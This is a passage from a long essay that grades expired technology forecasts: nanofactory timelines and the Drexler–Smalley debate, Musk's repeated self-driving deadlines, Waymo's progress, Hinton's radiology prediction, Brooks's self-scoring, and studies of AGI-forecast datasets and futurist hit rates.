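The firmest dates came from a small advocacy group, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, founded in December 2002. That July, its research director, Chris Phoenix, had written in *Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast* (2002) that it was "impossible to give a sensible timeline" because too many things could cause delays. Yet early in 2003 the Center announced that the technology might exist by 2010, likely would by 2015 and "almost certainly will by 2020". That August, according to KurzweilAI's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Phoenix said there was very little doubt that it would be developed within three decades, or by 2033. His statement is compatible with the Center's, but it expresses similar confidence only for a date 13 years later.

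The Center reviewed its record in *CRN at Five Years Old* (Treder, 2008), where Mike Treder, its executive director, listed the new dates beside the original ones.

| Confidence, 2003 | Date | Confidence, revised by 2008 | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Might | 2010 | Might | 2010 to 2015 |
| Likely will | 2015 | "More plausibly will" | 2015 to 2020 |
| Almost certainly will | 2020 | Almost certainly will | 2020 to 2025 |

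To his credit, Treder kept the old dates visible. By his account, the dates had slipped about five years in the five years since the Center began, the same rate at which ITER's first operation slipped. He presented this as good news because, he said, mainstream scientists had meanwhile moved from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so", and the gap was closing. He did not name any of these scientists, and even if he was right about them, the two groups could have been converging on a wrong date.

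Treder also wrote that unless the Center could show that the technology was urgent, people might treat its other positions as merely academic. An organisation in that situation has a strong reason to prefer early dates, even if no one in it is being dishonest. The last of the revised dates expired at the end of 2025 without a nanofactory, and the wording "almost certainly" makes the failed forecast hard to excuse.

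Government officials also moved their dates. In March 2005 Mihail Roco, a leading planner of the American nanotechnology programme, expected its "fourth generation" to start in 2020 and peak in 2030. The Foresight Institute noticed that this was five years later than in an earlier article of his. Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future* similarly predicted "molecular nanosystems", in which single molecules serve as devices, after 2015–2020. This milestone is defined much more loosely than Drexler's, and it would be hard to say when anyone had reached it.

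### Drexler against Smalley

Some scientists thought no date was right because the machines were impossible. The best known was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. He said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology. In 2001 he raised two objections to assemblers in *Scientific American*. He argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit because they would be made of atoms themselves. They would also be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and stay attached.

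The two men debated this in four letters, which Chemical & Engineering News published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would position whole molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machines) do, and the atoms would stay attached to their neighbours during the reaction.

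Smalley then asked what chemistry the machines would use. Enzymes work in water, he said, and can't make silicon crystals, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. Machines that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said that holding the molecules in the right position would prevent most unwanted reactions, and that his calculations showed well-chosen reactions could be as reliable as switches in a computer. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions would be anything but "very, very short".

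Drexler won the argument about fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler did not hold. The argument about chemistry was harder to settle. Smalley overstated his case when he said that enzymes work only in water, because some also work in organic solvents, and he did not prove that dry mechanosynthesis was impossible. But Drexler was offering calculations about machines that nobody knew how to build, and only experiments could show how many reactions were reliable. The Foresight Institute later claimed that nobody had suggested any flaws in his analysis, which is hard to reconcile with Smalley's letters.

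Drexler ended his first letter by quoting Smalley's own remark that when scientists say something is possible, "they're probably underestimating how long it will take", and that when they say it is impossible, they are probably wrong. Drexler quoted it for the point about impossibility, but his own dates have since turned out to underestimate how long molecular nanotechnology would take.

### The 2006 review and the 2007 roadmap

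Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) came close to being one. Its committee examined self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them, and found that manufacturers already used it for materials and simple devices. But simple self-assembly cannot correct errors. If each part had a one-in-a-million chance of joining incorrectly, a product with a million parts would come out perfect about 37% of the time, and one with ten million parts about once in 22,000 attempts.

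The committee then considered machines of Drexler's kind, which would need very low error rates, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. It acknowledged that there were technical arguments that engineers could eventually achieve this, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict how well such systems would perform or which research path would lead to them. It set no date for the machines and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

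It did work out a date for a related technology. Chip factories at the time could make wires 90 nanometres wide. If the smallest feature kept halving every five years, it would shrink to about a third of a nanometre, roughly the size of an atom, in about forty years, or around 2046. In 1993 Drexler had used trends in miniaturisation to reach 2015, which shows how much such dates depend on the assumed rate.

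The Foresight Institute and Battelle, a non-profit that manages several American national laboratories, published *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), a roadmap toward atomically precise manufacturing. More than 70 scientists, theorists and business leaders had worked on it for three years, according to KurzweilAI's *Nanotechnology Roadmap officially released* (2008). Drexler, whose book had appeared 21 years earlier, called it the first broad effort to work out how to extend existing laboratory techniques step by step, in *Nanotechnology roadmap published* (2007). Unlike the fusion planners' dates, which were attached to an existing programme, most of the early dates for nanotechnology had no programme behind them.

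### Did the money go to the wrong research?

In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler argued that his idea had helped win public funding for nanotechnology, but that the term and the money then went to other work. He had already made a similar complaint in the introduction to a later edition of *Engines of Creation*. There he wrote that the multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative, which the United States launched in 2001, seemed from a distance to be pursuing his vision, but that a closer look "showed a different reality".

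There is good evidence that the meaning of "nanotechnology" changed. The New Atlantis reported in 2004 that when politicians discussed the industrial potential of nanotechnology, they were thinking of Drexler's molecular manufacturing, not of products such as stain-free trousers. Drexler had already warned in his 1991 book that people were using the word for very small microtechnology and that this would cause confusion, so he did not invent the change afterwards as an excuse.

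The argument that the funding never came is less convincing as a defence of the dates. Gore's question in 1992 did assume generous funding, so Drexler could fairly say that nobody tested his fifteen-year answer, although he described it as the answer he commonly gave. *Engines of Creation* is harder to defend this way because it predicted that the effort would come. Drexler wrote that the military advantages alone would make progress "almost inevitable" and that assemblers were "unavoidable". If governments then failed to fund them, that was partly a failure of the forecast. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology has even less of an excuse, because it published its dates two years after the American programme began, when Drexler was already complaining that people used the word "nanotechnology" for other things.

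Bayesian Investor makes a similar defence, arguing that the vision assumed a government still capable of something like the Manhattan Project, and that the United States had lost this ability by the 1970s. If so, the assumption was already false when Drexler wrote the book. More money would probably have produced more experiments and might have settled the argument with Smalley, but it could not have guaranteed that the chemistry would work.

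### What researchers can build now

The first step Drexler had proposed, designing proteins, came sooner than he had expected. In a 1990 afterword, he reported that William DeGrado and colleagues at the chemical company DuPont had designed one from scratch in 1988, and wrote that progress had been faster than his book might suggest. Protein design has since become far more powerful. Researchers now use AI to design proteins unlike any in nature, and living cells can make them. In 2024 David Baker received half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts proteins' shapes.

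Other researchers have learned to position single atoms. In 1990 a team at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, but the pattern was stable only near absolute zero. By 2004 physicists in Australia could put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. They covered the silicon with hydrogen, removed selected hydrogen atoms with a very sharp tip, and let phosphorus bond to the exposed silicon. In 2017 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a molecular machine that can make any of four versions of a product by using an arm to move a molecule between two reactive sites.

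These results are impressive, but none of these devices can build virtually any structure or make a copy of itself. Designed proteins are also the kind of molecular machinery that Smalley accepted, since cells make them in water. Some of Drexler's admirers now expect powerful molecular technology to look more like biology than clockwork. They may be right, but counting AI-designed proteins as late fulfilment of his forecasts would mean reinterpreting those forecasts. Even his own Foresight Institute has not made that claim. Writing for the institute in 2018, James Lewis recalled the ten- and twenty-year figures from 1994 and admitted that there was "no sign that anyone is close", though he saw promising progress toward very limited prototypes.

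### Who was left to grade the forecasts?

Lewis also wondered whether the technology would always appear to be about twenty years away, and suggested that it might be time to revisit the timelines. His few paragraphs came at the end of a post about someone else's prediction for 2042, but they are among the closest things to a public reckoning by the idea's promoters. Five years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson had assessed progress differently in *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias. He argued that Drexler's physics was useful but compatible with progress taking centuries or even millennia, and guessed that the world had come 10–30% of the way in 27 years. At a steady pace, the technology would arrive between 2076 and 2256.

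By then the community had become very small. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found only a few small non-profits working explicitly on the subject, and little explicit attention from academics. Scientists who worked on useful parts of the problem, such as building structures from DNA, had never promised a nanofactory, so they had no reason to explain why none had been built. Smalley had died in 2005, and Drexler later turned to writing about AI.

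Missed dates for molecular nanotechnology were easier to ignore than those for fusion. ITER's managers had to tell the seven members paying for the machine when it would be late, and Helion had investors and a customer. Nobody was building a nanofactory, so nobody had to announce a delay. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology did announce one in 2008, but its later deadlines seem to have passed without a similar review.

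## What happened when short deadlines for self-driving cars and AI radiology ran out?

People who forecast self-driving cars usually set dates one to ten years away. Many were still running their companies when the dates passed, and a few have repeatedly missed much the same deadline. Part of what they promised does exist, unlike the nanofactory. People in more than a dozen American cities can hail a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat.

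Engineers grade automated driving on a scale. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but a person has to supervise it. At level 4 it drives itself within a chosen area and in suitable weather, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could. Many forecasters promised "full autonomy" without saying which level they meant.

### Musk's moving year

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has forecast self-driving Teslas almost every year since 2015. He has also predicted AGI on similarly short timelines. The table lists his main self-driving forecasts and what he said around the time each one lapsed.

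| Made | Forecast | Due | What happened, and what Musk said |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | End of 2017 | Missed. By May 2017 he was giving another two years before drivers could sleep at the wheel. |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed. In February 2018 he said Tesla could have done it with code written specially for the trip, and gave it three to six months more. |
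| February 2019 | Every feature of full self-driving: "That is not a question mark" | End of 2019 | Missed. In July 2020 he was confident of basic level 5 ability that year. |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis, "next year for sure" | 2020 | Missed. In April 2020 he said the software still looked good for that year and that regulators were the big unknown. |
| January 2021 | Cars drive more reliably than people | End of 2021 | Missed. That July he wrote that he had not expected the problem to be so hard. |
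| April 2022 | Software matches or exceeds human drivers | End of 2022 | Missed. In May 2023 he said full autonomy looked likely that year. |
| July 2023 | Better than a human driver | End of 2023 | Missed. He had added, "I've been wrong in the past". |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | End of 2025 | Tesla's Texas taxis missed it by weeks. Its Californian ones still carry safety drivers. |
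| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the American population | End of 2025 | Missed. In January 2026 he forecast a quarter to half of the country by the end of 2026. |

When a deadline passed, Musk usually moved the date. When he admitted any fault, it was that he tended to be too optimistic, and he seldom examined why a particular forecast had failed. He could have corrected for his optimism by giving later dates, but he kept forecasting success within about a year.

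Musk made several of his forecasts conditional on regulatory approval, but that can't excuse the early misses, because the technology wasn't ready. In March 2021, after the million robotaxis had failed to appear, Car and Driver reported that Tesla had told California's regulator its software was not capable of autonomous driving.

Tesla's lawyers offered a different defence when investors sued in 2023, alleging that Musk had misled them about the schedule. They argued that his statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism, and a judge dismissed the case the following year. The argument may be legally sound, but "next year for sure" is a specific forecast, and calling it puffery amounts to disowning it.

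The most recent date came in October 2026, when Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told shareholders that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). If this is roughly the "complete autonomy" predicted in December 2015, the expected date has moved from the end of 2017 to the spring of 2027. It has slipped by about 0.87 years per year, almost the same rate as for ITER's deuterium–tritium experiments.

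Some Tesla owners paid for unsupervised driving in cars with an older computer called Hardware 3, but Tesla has acknowledged that these cars cannot support it. A later deadline will not fulfill the promise to these owners unless they also get new hardware. Lambert reported that the question Tesla skipped came from shareholders, who asked when the owners would learn whether they would get a free upgrade.

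Some of Musk's forecasts did come true. In June 2025 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's house by the 28th, and one did. He also said that Tesla would start producing the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel, in 2026, and production began slowly that year. Both were specific things that Tesla could do once or on a small scale, which is much easier than making every car safe on every road.

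### What other companies did

Musk renewed his forecast unusually often, but many other executives made similar ones. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, kept a list of twenty such forecasts that he had found on one web page in March 2017. Eighteen had expired by the end of 2025, and Brooks (2026) counted all eighteen as failures in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He does not consider a car driverless if it can call a person for help, so a more lenient judge might have counted one or two as successes.

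Several carmakers admitted before their deadlines that they had been too optimistic. Daimler's chairman said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025. In November 2019 his successor announced a "reality check" (Brooks, 2020) and admitted that making the cars safe was harder than the company had expected. Ford promised in 2016 to put a car without a steering wheel into a ride service by 2021. Its chief executive, Jim Hackett, said in April 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon such cars would arrive. These executives gave up money and prestige by admitting this early, and customers and investors could act on the correction.

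General Motors planned to start a robotaxi service in big cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch and first carried paying passengers in San Francisco in 2022. The following year, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and the company was not entirely open about it. General Motors suspended the service, then closed it down in December 2024. A simple record of hits and misses would not show that Cruise launched three years late and later shut down.

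### Are there driverless cars yet?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. It operated in 15 cities at the end of October 2026 (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*), and the company said that month that it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week. In California it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, a record for the state, but its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

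Tesla runs taxis with no supervisor in the car in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, but it serves only small parts of most of them. By early December it had registered 1,958 driverless vehicles in Texas, about 0.2% of the million that Musk had promised for 2020. Amazon's Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August.

| Milestone | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone can ride with nobody in the driver's seat | Reached in 2020, when Waymo opened its service in the suburbs of Phoenix to the public |
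| Rides between most addresses in a major city | Reached in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote staff helping the cars |
| Rides in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | Not reached |
| A privately owned car drives without supervision | Not reached; Tesla expects it around the second quarter of 2027 |
| A car drives itself anywhere, in any conditions | Not reached |

Within five years of 2016, the public was riding in driverless taxis in at least one place, as some forecasters had predicted that year, so anyone who had said this was decades away was badly wrong. Musk and most of the executives on Brooks's list had promised more. It would be unfair to call self-driving cars a failure because nobody sells a level 5 car, but a Waymo ride in Phoenix does not fulfil a promise that Tesla's customers could sleep on the way to work.

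The remote staff make even the second milestone debatable. They do not steer, but they can tell a stuck car to turn left or ignore a broken signal. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but they also sent so many requests for confirmation that replies came late and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks concluded that Waymo had too few people on duty. Passengers would probably still call the cars driverless, though an investor who wanted to know whether Waymo had eliminated its labour costs might disagree.

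Waymo has also been more careful with its dates. It promised two new cities for 2025 and opened both. Its plans then became more ambitious. In February 2026, when it served six metropolitan areas, it said new funding would help it enter more than 20 additional cities that year. Hong counted about nine American cities added by the end of October.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the best-known forecast about AI in medicine. At a conference in Toronto in autumn 2016, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He said, "People should stop training radiologists now." The shorter deadline passed in 2021 and the longer one in autumn 2026.

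Hospitals kept hiring and training radiologists, and they still want more than they can find. Steve Lohr reported in The New York Times in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress that year that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places and that vacancy rates for radiologists were at an all-time high.

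Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected that in a few years radiologists and AI systems would interpret most scans together. He made this concession more than a year before his outer limit of ten years ran out.

Some evidence from the time supports the narrower meaning. In April 2017 Siddhartha Mukherjee quoted Hinton in The New Yorker as saying that radiologists would move from perceptual work, which a well-trained pigeon could probably do, to "far more cognitive things". So Hinton was distinguishing reading images from the rest of the job years before either deadline. But his original advice that hospitals stop training radiologists fits the broader meaning better, because it would make little sense if he expected the job only to change.

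How well AI reads medical images depends on the images. In the MASAI trial, which followed more than 100,000 Swedish women, software sorted mammograms by risk so that one radiologist instead of two could read most of them. Radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. This is excellent evidence that Hinton was right about the direction of change, although the trial tested people working with AI rather than AI alone. *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025) tested general-purpose models on 50 difficult cases of many kinds. Specialists diagnosed 83% correctly, and the best model, GPT-5, diagnosed 30%. Models have improved so much since then that this result doesn't show what they could do when the ten years ended.

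Hinton's reply is a clear case of the off-on-timing defence, which Philip Tetlock also heard often from political experts whose forecasts had failed. The defence can be fair, but only if the forecast is still informative without its date. Hinton's is, unlike Simon's chess forecast, because many doctors in 2016 would have denied that software would ever read scans better than they did.

The defence also has to leave the forecaster open to being wrong again. Someone who says only that the direction was right could go on saying so for a century. Hinton should name a new date for the original milestone, specify which scans he means, and say whether the AI would be working alone. "In a few years" is a start, but it refers to radiologists and AI working together, which is an easier milestone than AI outperforming radiologists.

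Finally, the delay must not have undermined the forecaster's advice. A doctor in the United States usually spends five years training as a radiologist after medical school. If programmes had taken Hinton's advice and closed to new entrants in 2016, they would have stopped producing new radiologists around 2021, as demand was rising. Hinton can in this way defend his view of where the technology was heading, but not his advice, because it depended on the date being right.

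### How Brooks grades himself

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He wanted to dampen what he saw as irrational excitement. Each prediction has one or more labels: "NET" (no earlier than a given year), "BY" (by a given year) or "NIML" (not in my lifetime, meaning not before 2050). He colours each date to show whether it proved accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

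In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though they were a little too optimistic overall. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he judged seven more before their dates arrived. He marked six correct and conceded that he had been wrong to predict that companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. Nineteen predictions remain open, none due before 2030.

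Brooks readily admits error when events have moved more slowly than he expected. He had written that electric cars would reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027, and now calls that "probably wildly optimistic", since their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He says much the same about his prediction for people on Mars. He still counts the electric-car prediction as correct, because "no earlier than 2027" is true however late the 30% share is reached. Of his 18 predictions about cars and transport, only one includes a date by which something would happen. The other 17 can fail only if a technology arrives before the stated date, so he could have given much later dates for most of them without being wrong so far.

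The real test of Brooks's predictions is therefore whether a technology arrives before his date, and he has been lenient with the clearest case. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. He acknowledged in his scorecards that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He did not mark himself wrong, because people help the cars remotely and pick-up points are less flexible than a human driver's. He calls such cases "hemming and hawing".

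Brooks has some evidence on his side. In a comment dated January 2019, which he reprinted a year later, he said that a truly driverless car would have nobody operating it even remotely. He wrote this long before he needed it to defend his prediction. But Waymo's remote staff give advice and do not drive, and he did not mention remote staff in the original prediction. He also applied the rule inconsistently. When he judged his prediction that 50 big cities would not have such services before 2028, he agreed to count cars with remote help. Counting them did not change the result, because Waymo was nowhere near 50 cities. If cars with remote help count, his 2032 prediction has already failed.

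He may also have judged the 50-city prediction too soon. He reasoned that Waymo would reach ten cities in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in a year. By October, months later, Waymo had reached 15 cities and listed another 15 as next, so it would need to grow a little more than threefold to reach 50. He will probably still be right.

On AI, Brooks graded himself most generously on his prediction that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as that thing, though he admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the invention would be. The larger problem is that language models are a form of deep learning, and the same scorecard describes how engineers build them from deep networks, so the prediction as worded has not come true. He was close, however, in predicting that conversational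 agents that keep track of long-term context would reach the laboratory no earlier than 2023 and the public in 2025.

Brooks's scorecard also leaves out views he never turned into predictions. In January 2020 he called the achievements of machine learning "rather pathetic" beside human performance and worried about what would happen when the bubble burst. ChatGPT appeared less than three years later. His AI table has no row for programming or mathematics, where progress has been dramatic. Of its 14 rows, six are about robots, where he has been much closer to the truth, and five are about what researchers, journalists or investors would think. He sensibly chose subjects he knew, but his grades are therefore a poor measure of how well he foresaw what AI software could do.

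His comments on Tesla show the same gap. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's Cybercabs, which have no steering wheels, were "years away from any realistic deployment". They began carrying paying passengers in Austin that September. His summer update still said that all Tesla's taxis had a human driver inside or following behind, although the company had been running some without a supervisor on board since January. Neither remark appears in his prediction tables, so he will not colour-code them.

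Brooks has kept his promise to report every year, and he has left his old posts online, so readers can check him. He says he has never altered the original predictions, but his 2020 scorecard lists the first restricted driverless taxi service as no earlier than 2022, while both 2026 posts list 2021. This is probably a copying error, and it may not change the grade. Settling which year he chose would require an archived copy of the 2018 post.

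## How accurate have expired technology forecasts been?

Most forecasters whose old predictions people still remember are unusual, including Musk and Brooks. To measure how accurate forecasts usually are, several researchers have collected many of them and counted how many came true. Hit rates in most of these collections range from 3% to about 70%. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the forecasts and what they accepted as a success.

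### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute by searching the literature back to 1950. It contained 95 predicted dates for human-level AI, 62 from experts and 33 from journalists, writers and other amateurs. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if the forecaster gave one with a 50% chance. When a forecaster had predicted only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, Armstrong left the date unchanged because the list had about as many of each.

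The predicted dates for AI varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. Armstrong and colleagues later reported that, excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for amateurs. About a third of the expert forecasts (34%) and 39% of the amateur ones put AI between 16 and 25 years away. Fifteen forecasts had already expired and failed, and the waits they predicted were distributed in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' dates were indistinguishable from the amateurs' and from dates that had already proved wrong.

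One explanation for the cluster is that a date about twenty years away makes a forecaster's work sound relevant but expires too late to embarrass the forecaster. The evidence for this is weak, as Armstrong and Sotala themselves said. A third of the forecasts fall in one ten-year band, which is only a modest peak.

They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them, which Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine named the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. They could estimate the forecaster's expected year of death for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) gave a date within five years of it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, ran a different test on a revised version of the data. If the theory were right, older forecasters would predict shorter waits, but the group's *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation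 of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is close to zero.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to predict AI poorly. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years makes such a prediction once or twice in a career and may never learn whether it was right.

### Problems with the sample

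AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65, removing duplicates, survey results that the compilers had entered as one person's forecast, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and statements that weren't about general AI. It also added a few missing predictions. It interpreted the statements differently from Armstrong, whose method could put the forecasts "in about 100 years" and "within 100 years" fifty years apart, though the people who made them probably meant much the same thing.

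Armstrong and Sotala thought that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones because the two looked so alike. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* raises a more serious objection to this inference. Forecasts with a shorter wait between the forecast and its predicted date expire first, so the failures should have a shorter average wait than the whole set even if forecasters' habits never change. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the twelve forecasts have failed: three ten-year ones, two twenty-year ones and one thirty-year one. Their average wait is about 17 years, against 20 for the whole set. If the real failures and the whole set look the same, recent forecasters may have been giving shorter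 waits than earlier ones, or the fifteen real failures may be too few to tell.

In the group's direct comparison, forecasts made before and after 2000 predicted similar waits. But all six forecasts made before 1980 gave waits below the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Most researchers of that period were less hopeful. The median answer in Michie's 1972 survey was fifty years, so the famous early forecasts seem to have come from the field's optimists.

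Muehlhauser found that the revised collection was also narrow. About 70% of its 65 forecasts came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Its compilers worked for an institute in the same social circle, and Muehlhauser suspected that compilers who knew more machine learning researchers would have found a different set. He declined to draw strong conclusions from any pattern in the data.

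There is also reason to doubt that experts' forecasts resemble everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* divides the forecasters more finely. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working specifically on AGI, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The last group had only six members, so its median is unreliable. Grouping all the researchers together as "experts" hid the 18-year gap between the first two medians. That gap does not show which group is more accurate, and it may exist because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

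Even if all these criticisms are correct, the forecasts still vary widely. When forecasters disagree by fifty years, then no matter who turns out to be right, most of them must be badly wrong.

### Futurists and science fiction writers

Reviews of general futurism can provide a meaningful hit rate because they cover hundreds of different events, whereas forecasts of human-level AI all depend on one. A software engineer went through a Wikipedia list of futurists and graded those whose predictions were old and clear enough to judge. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, Kurzweil 7% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to grade. The engineer thought the worst forecasters applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to every subject and never seriously examined their past errors.

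For comparison, he added people he remembered as good forecasters, which was not a fair way to choose them. One was the economist Bryan Caplan, who scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. That score shows good judgement about which bets to take, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone can foresee a new technology.

Arb Research, a consultancy, graded predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It chose writers famous for their fiction to try to avoid selecting people for their accuracy, but it graded only predictions from their non-fiction. Its staff searched 475 files, covering about a third of the three writers' published non-fiction, and contractors helped score the predictions. Among predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, which the main results cover, Asimov and Clarke each got about half right and Heinlein got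 about 35% right.

The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already widely known, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to. Some correct predictions were more impressive than others. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, when many people expected astronauts to get there much sooner, though he also wrongly expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen. He also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have conquered it, so one of the two had to be correct.

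### Japan returns to its old forecasts

The largest collection of forecasts comes from the Japanese government, which has surveyed experts about the next thirty years of technology roughly every five years since 1971. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts estimate when each development will happen, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again, which usually brings their estimates closer together. The median becomes the official forecast. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that twelve expert panels reviewed the first five surveys, which covered more than 4,000 topics, and judged that about 70% had come true, fully or in part.

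The panels did not check the dates, which makes this result hard to compare with the futurists' record, which looks far worse. They asked only whether a development had happened by the time of the review, because the exact date was often hard to establish. A forecast for 1985 that came true in 2005 therefore counted as a success. The 70% is good evidence that Japan's experts could name technologies that would eventually arrive, but almost no evidence that they could predict the dates.

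Many of the successes were also only partial. According to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), 28% of the topics in the first survey had fully come true about twenty years later, compared with 10% in the fifth, where another 58% had come true in part. The panels were sometimes generous with partial credit. By the end of 2009, they had given it to "artificial intelligence technology that mimics the thought process in the brain", which experts had expected in 2017, and to tourist trips around the Earth by spaceship.

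A later review reached the same overall figure with a different method. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) assessed 1,596 topics from surveys in the 1990s and around 2001. Researchers searched press releases and news reports for evidence, sent unclear cases to a network of experts, and had specialists review the results. About 70% of the topics had come true at least partly, but a topic could count as partly realized even if it was poorly defined and had come true "to some extent".

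Where Yokoo gives successive dates, some slipped badly. In 1977 the experts expected a way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. The ninth survey, in 2009, put a drug for this at 2023, so the expected date moved 30 years later over 32 years. Other forecasts predicted advances too late. In the sixth survey, experts expected the first livestock cloned from an ordinary body cell in 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, in February 1997, just after the experts had answered.

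### Why the hit rates differ so much

| Forecasts | How the reviewers chose them | Who judged them | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan's surveys, 1971–1992 | Every topic in the surveys | Panels of experts | About 70%, including partial successes and ignoring dates |
| Asimov | Non-fiction, found by text search | A consultancy and its contractors | About 50% |
| Heinlein | The same | The same | About 35% |
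| Dixon | Wikipedia's list of futurists | One engineer | 10% |
| Kurzweil | The same | The same | 7% |
| Kaku | The same | The same | 3% |

The table is a poor basis for ranking forecasters because the choice of judge and list of predictions can affect a score more than the choice of forecaster. Kurzweil gave himself 86%, while volunteers gave him between 24% and 42%, depending on the predictions and the graders. The predictions also differ in scope, since Japan's officials asked about specific lines of research already under way, while Kaku and Kurzweil wrote for the public about sweeping changes in daily life.

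Like Armstrong's grading of Kurzweil, nearly all these reviews lack a comparison with other people's forecasts. Arb sensibly tried to deal with this by scoring the forecasts' difficulty, but the scorers had to guess, decades later, what had seemed obvious when the forecasts were made.

### Experts who expected too little

Claude Shannon warned in 1963, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that people extrapolate in straight lines while technology tends to grow exponentially, so their predictions are usually "far too conservative". The best evidence of this in AI comes from two surveys by the researcher Katja Grace. In 2016 she asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and in 2022 she put the same questions to a larger and mostly new group. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the median dates with what had happened by 2023. The table gives some of his results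 and adds a more recent one for mathematics.

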